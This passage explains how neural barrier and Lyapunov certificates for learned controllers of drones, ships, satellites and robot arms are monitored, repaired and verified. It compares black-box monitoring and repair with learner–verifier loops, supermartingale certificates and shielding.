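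A constant positive B would also score 100% on both measures, for any controller. The safety term in the training loss penalises a positive B at unsafe states, which discourages this solution during retraining. But the loss doesn't discourage B = 0 everywhere, which gives a loss of exactly zero and also scores 100% on both measures. The repaired B is clearly not constant, since a non-negative constant would have an NDR of 100%. Still, high scores alone are weak evidence that a barrier function is useful, because a useless one can score perfectly.

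A score for separation would be easy to add. The unsafe set is known even in the black-box setting, so one can sample states from it and compute the share where B is negative. This requires neither the equations of motion nor runs of the system. It would also cover unsafe states that the controller avoids.

### Repairing only the certificate

For the ship, the controller SABLAS learned was already safe close to 100% of the time, but its barrier function had much lower BR and NDR. Yu and colleagues therefore retrained only B, with CertPM as the monitor. They monitored 15,000 runs in the first round and another 20,000 in the second.

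Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger plot how many times B broke its conditions in individual test runs, out of 50. The number of violations fell markedly after the repair. They ran the same kind of test on the drone, retraining B for a fixed controller, and BR and NDR rose there too.

The ship result is harder to interpret than the drone result. The controller didn't change, so the repair made no trip safer, and its only value is in how well B now works as evidence of safety. But the ship is almost never in an unsafe state, so test runs are very unlikely to reveal whether B has the wrong sign there. Raising B everywhere would reduce the plotted violations just as a real improvement would. For this task in particular, a separation score on sampled unsafe states would be more informative than further runs.

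The amount of data is also large. The 35,000 runs of three minutes and twenty seconds each add up to 81 days of sailing. A simulator can produce this quickly, but few people could collect it with a real ship. The 1,000 drone runs add up to about 33 hours of flight.

### Repairing a Lyapunov function

SABLAS doesn't train a Lyapunov function, so Yu and colleagues extended its code to learn one, V, for the drone. They then used CertPM to repair V and the controller together. They scored the repair by the decreasing rate, the share of time during which V falls as the Lyapunov condition requires. It rose from 83.13% to 91.32%.

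V thus failed to decrease 8.68% of the time, about half as often as before. As with NDR, a score below 100% does not prove stability. The score also does not cover the other two Lyapunov conditions, so a function could decrease steadily along a run even if its minimum is far from the goal.

This repair took 25,000 monitored runs, in which CertPM found 3,000 violations. Yu and colleagues remark that Lyapunov functions need much more training data than barrier functions, but they don't say why. A plausible reason is that V has to decrease at every state outside the goal set, whereas B may decrease as long as it doesn't do so too fast.

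### Early warnings from PredPM

To see whether PredPM can warn of danger in advance, Yu and colleagues plotted its three time estimates along individual runs of the drone and the ship. The estimate for reaching a state with B < 0 turned negative before the one for reaching the unsafe set. In those runs, a monitor that tracked B would have raised an alarm before the vehicle became unsafe. PredPM predicted breaches of the rate condition more often than it predicted reaching either B < 0 or the unsafe set.

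The plots show that early warning is possible, but not how reliable it is. Measuring that would require counting, over many runs, how many collisions PredPM predicted and how often it gave false alarms, and recording how far ahead it predicted each collision. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Yu and Žikelić also co-wrote, comes closer to this for systems with random disturbances. It counts the runs in which an alarm went off and measures the delay.

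The drone table is also somewhat at odds with these warnings. B can only fall below zero before a collision if it separates safe states from unsafe ones. After the drone repairs, B was non-negative almost all the time, including in unsafe states, so an alarm triggered by a negative B would have missed nearly all of the remaining unsafe time. PredPM could still have warned through its other two estimates, or through a positive threshold for B.

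### The limits that Yu and colleagues state

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, without a guarantee of correctness, a repaired controller could perform worse than the original. They never saw this in their experiments, but they tested only two tasks and a handful of repairs, so they could easily have missed a problem that occurs in one repair out of ten.

They also recommend the method only for controllers that already work fairly well, for example with an SR of at least 90%. Earlier work by Žikelić and others had found that training a controller together with a certificate depends on a good starting controller. The drone started at 93.99% and the ship near 100%, so the experiments don't show what happens below 90%. Even 90% is low in everyday terms, since a drone at that rate spends 12 seconds of every two-minute flight in an unsafe state.

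A more convincing test of a repair of this kind would include at least the following:

- Score the repaired networks on fresh runs that played no part in the monitoring, the retraining or the choice of thresholds. Yu and colleagues did use further runs for scoring.
- Report how many runs had a collision and how many reached the goal. Even 50 random runs without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of runs end in one. Getting that figure below 1% takes 299 collision-free runs.
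- Measure separation by sampling unsafe states directly, especially near the edge of the unsafe set, and reporting how often B is negative there.
- Repeat the retraining with several random seeds and show the spread, next to the results of equally long training on ordinary, unflagged states.

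## When to verify before deployment and when to monitor and repair

In the white-box setting, a verification program can sometimes prove a repaired controller safe, which no number of test runs can do. Žikelić and Henzinger worked on such verification for several years before the monitoring paper.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, built a learner–verifier loop for systems with random disturbances. Their certificate proves that the system reaches a stable region with probability 1, but not that it avoids obstacles on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) extended the work to include obstacle avoidance in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*.

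### A certificate for systems with noise

The system moves in discrete steps, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t), ω_t), where ω_t is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. The controller should reach a target set without entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p. The certificate for this is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function V that meets four conditions:

- **Non-negativity:** V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
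- **Initial condition:** V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- **Safety condition:** V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- **Expected decrease:** at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

V is high near unsafe states, whereas the barrier function B of the earlier sections is low there. For p = 0.95, V starts at 1 or less and must reach at least 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 before the system can become unsafe, although on average V falls at every step.

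The proof bounds V by the same argument that bounds a gambler's money. A gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average holdings would exceed the initial dollar. Likewise, V has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the system avoids the unsafe set with probability at least 95%.

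The fixed drop ε also proves that the run reaches either the target or the unsafe level with probability 1, because V can't keep falling by ε on average without becoming negative. The expected number of steps until then is at most V(x_0)/ε, which is 100 steps if V starts at 1 and ε is 0.01. The certificate can't prove p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1.

### Checking every state with a finite grid

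The learner trains π and V together on a loss built from these conditions. The verifier then divides the state space into a grid of cells and computes guaranteed bounds on V over each cell to check the initial and safety conditions. Expected decrease is harder to check because it involves an average over the noise. Lechner and colleagues bound this average by dividing the range of the noise into small pieces, bounding V on each piece and weighting the bounds by probability, because random samples would give only a statistical estimate.

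To cover the states between grid points, the verifier applies a stricter condition at each grid point x̃:

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τ·K, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

Every state is within τ of a grid point x̃, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. Moving a distance τ from x̃ changes V by at most L_V·τ. It also changes the next state by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and so changes V at the next state by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. These two changes to V add up to at most τ·K, so if V falls by more than τ·K on average at a grid point, it also falls on average at every state within τ of that point. If L_V = 2 and the other two constants are 1, then K = 6, and V must fall by more than 0.06 on average at each grid point when τ = 0.01, or by more than 0.6 when τ = 0.1.

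Failing grid points and the corners of failing cells go into the learner's training data. The learner retrains both networks, the verifier refines the grid, and the loop repeats until every check passes or time runs out. Some failures are false alarms, because V can meet the real condition at a point and still miss the stricter one. A finer grid removes these. If the loop runs out of time, the controller may still be safe, but there is no proof.

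Žikelić and colleagues gave the loop three hours on each of three small tasks. The highest probabilities they could prove were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles.

They also tested the loop as a repair method, starting from controllers with a fifth of the usual initial training. When they kept the controller fixed and learned only V, verification failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the controller, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum, so having a full model doesn't remove the need for a good starting controller.

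A successful check proves the result for the model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. The loop requires the equations of motion, the noise distribution and a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. It also requires a bounded state space, because a finite grid of fixed-size cells can't cover an unbounded one.

The number of cells is the main practical limit. With 100 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and the eight-dimensional delivery drone needs 10^16. At a million checks per second, one pass over the drone's grid would take more than 300 years, even if the grid left out the positions of other drones.

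### Replacing the verifier with a monitor

In the December 2025 talk, Žikelić presents the monitoring paper as a change to this loop. The learner can still work in the black-box setting but the verifier can't, so a monitor takes the verifier's place and supplies observed violations as counterexamples. The two loops differ in most other respects:

| | Learner–verifier loop | Monitor and repair |
|---|---|---|
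| Model needed | Equations of motion and noise distribution | None, but one must be able to run the system |
| States covered | Every state in a bounded space | States observed on sampled runs |
| Guarantee on success | Reaches the target safely with probability at least p, in the model | None |
| Main cost | Grid grows exponentially with dimension | Many runs, such as 33 hours of simulated flight for the drone |

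Žikelić divides the wider research programme into theory, controller design and safe deployment. The learner–verifier loop is part of controller design. Safe deployment includes monitoring and shielding, which overrides a controller when it comes close to danger.

This placement fits PredPM's early warnings better than it fits the repair procedure. Yu and colleagues collected their repair data in simulation, where a collision does no damage, and they list using predictive monitors on deployed systems as future work. For a real drone, their repair loop would mostly be run before deployment.

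### Why one bad step proves little under noise

The 2024 monitor also doesn't carry over to systems with noise. Suppose V is 0.5 at some state, and the next step takes it to 0.9 with probability 0.2 and to 0.3 otherwise. The expected value is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so V falls by 0.08 on average and the condition holds. But V rises in one step out of five, and a monitor that compares successive values, like CertPM, would flag each rise as a violation. Over 20 such steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is almost 99%.

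Retraining on these flags could do harm because it would aim to make V decrease even under the worst disturbance, which may be impossible for any controller.

The opposite error, accepting an invalid certificate, is just as easy to make. If V goes from 0.5 to 0.3 with probability 0.8 and to 1.5 otherwise, its expected value rises to 0.54, so the certificate is invalid even though V decreases in four steps out of five on average.

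With a simulator, one could rerun the system from the same state and average the results. In the first example, it would take about 36 reruns to show, at two standard errors, that the expected value is below 0.5. That is a lot of work for one state, and a drone in flight can't repeat a step. Yu and colleagues leave repair for stochastic systems to future work.

### Accumulating evidence over a run

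Cao and colleagues solve the monitoring half of this problem by combining evidence from many steps. Their barrier function, like V, is high near danger and must not rise on average. The monitor keeps a score M that starts at 1. After each step it multiplies M by 1 + λ·δ, where δ is the change in the barrier value and λ ≥ 0 is a "bet" fixed before the step. If the certificate is valid, M doesn't rise on average either, so by the gambler's limit, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor can therefore keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5% per run by raising an alarm when M reaches 20.

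With a bet of 1, the unlucky step from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies M by 1.4, and M would need nine such factors in a row to reach 20. The monitor bets more when the barrier value has recently been rising and stops betting when it has been falling. A variable threshold can require stronger evidence early in a run, or weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms.

In their main tests, Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With two valid certificates and the default threshold, no starting state had a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. They also tested two invalid certificates, one that a new disturbance had broken and one that was wrong from the start. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 80% of starting states with the first and 78% with the second. With a simpler monitor that tracks only the ratio of the barrier value to its starting value, those figures were 18% and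 24%.

Detection on a single run is much less certain. Only about 47% of the runs with each invalid certificate raised an alarm, so a run without an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate is valid. An alarm also doesn't always mean danger, since no run became unsafe in the system with the new disturbance.

In the other system, 42.9% of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7%, and retraining the controller and barrier function on the collected runs reduced it to 0.04%. No run raised an alarm after retraining, but the fall in unsafe runs is better evidence that retraining worked, because a constant barrier function would never raise an alarm either.

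Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm whose controller turns camera images and a written task into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand:

| Out of 180 runs with a fault | Left the workspace | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 83 | 12 |
| Arm stops at the alarm | 19 | 10 |
| Corrected commands | 1 | 101 |

The stop made the arm much safer but didn't help it perform its task. In some of the runs that still ended badly, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence for an alarm had built up. The chosen threshold favours early alarms, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although none of the 30 fault-free runs produced a false alarm.

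The correction in the last row was also simpler than retraining a neural controller. They fitted a linear model of how the faulty arm responded to commands and adjusted the commands to compensate.

### Verifying only where the system can go next

When a model exists but the state space is too large to check, a monitor can verify a small part of it at a time. The monitor by Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If that region touches the unsafe set, the monitor checks the certificate along the part of its boundary (where B = 0) inside that region. If a check fails, a fail-safe can take over. The method works for ReLU barrier networks. Because these networks are piecewise linear, each check reduces to a set of linear inequalities that can be solved quickly.

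Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger tested their method on a satellite approaching another satellite, a task with six state variables. Verifying one barrier network over the whole state space had not finished after two hours. The controller acts every 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so the slowest step matters more than the average.

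For the network that was too slow to verify, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second prediction horizon and in 164 with a 20-second horizon. Not all of these violations occur on the satellite's actual path, because the region it checks also contains many states that the satellite will never visit. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but makes unnecessary interventions more likely.

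The method needs limits on the controller's actions but not access to the controller itself. It also needs a system model to compute the region, so it can't replace the 2024 monitor in the black-box setting. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a fail-safe may come too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified region.

### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

A new obstacle can make a valid certificate invalid. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first change only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find suitable values or show that none exist within the set limits. If neither this nor a change to the controller is enough, they retrain both networks inside the box.

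They then verify the result, including the steps on which the system enters or leaves the box. This repair therefore ends with a proof, unlike the one by Yu and colleagues, but it requires known equations without noise. It also relies on a grid with Lipschitz margins, as the learner–verifier loop does.

The method succeeded for all five new obstacles on each of four small benchmarks, reducing the controller's reward by an average of 16.2%. Retraining everything from scratch usually ran out of time. It succeeded in only three cases, where local repair was about 3 to 26 times faster, with an average of 17.3. The first repair on the pendulum benchmark took more than 15 minutes, so the machine may need to wait somewhere safe during a repair.

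### Shielding needs a safe fallback

A shield monitors the system and switches to a backup controller when it gets too close to the unsafe set. This protects the current run, which retraining can't do, but it works only if a safe fallback action exists at that moment. For example, a robot arm can usually lock its brakes, but a plane can't stop in mid-air. Yu and colleagues note that their method, unlike shielding, needs no backup controller and also corrects the faulty one.

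The shield also leaves the underlying fault in place, so it must intervene again on later runs. Lv and colleagues compared the shield with their repairs over 200 runs of a benchmark with three new obstacles. The shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds of computation, while the repairs took 96 seconds. The success rate was 97% with the shield and 100% with the repairs.

Whether shielding or repair takes less time depends largely on the number of runs. The shield took about 2.9 seconds per run, so the repairs saved time overall only after about 33 runs. On a second benchmark, the same calculation gives about 145 runs. For an obstacle that will be gone after a few runs, shielding takes less time.

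### Which method to use

- **The model is known and small:** Use the learner–verifier loop before deployment. With only a few state variables, a proof for every state is affordable.
- **The model is known but large:** Verify the certificate ahead of the running system, and have a fallback ready. Monitoring and repair in simulation can first remove common failures, so that the fallback is needed less often.
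- **The model is unknown:** Monitor and repair in a simulator, then test on fresh runs. Keep a fallback for deployment if one exists, because the repair comes without a guarantee. If engineers can at least list the terms that might occur in the equations, the method by Wooding and colleagues may still provide a proof.
- **There is noise:** If its distribution is known and the system is small, use a supermartingale certificate. Otherwise, accumulate evidence over whole runs, and don't retrain on single steps that look like violations.
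- **The environment has changed:** For a lasting obstacle and a known model without noise, repair the certificate locally and verify it. For a brief obstacle, use a shield. If the machine itself has changed, for example because a motor has worn out, the old equations no longer apply and the model counts as unknown.
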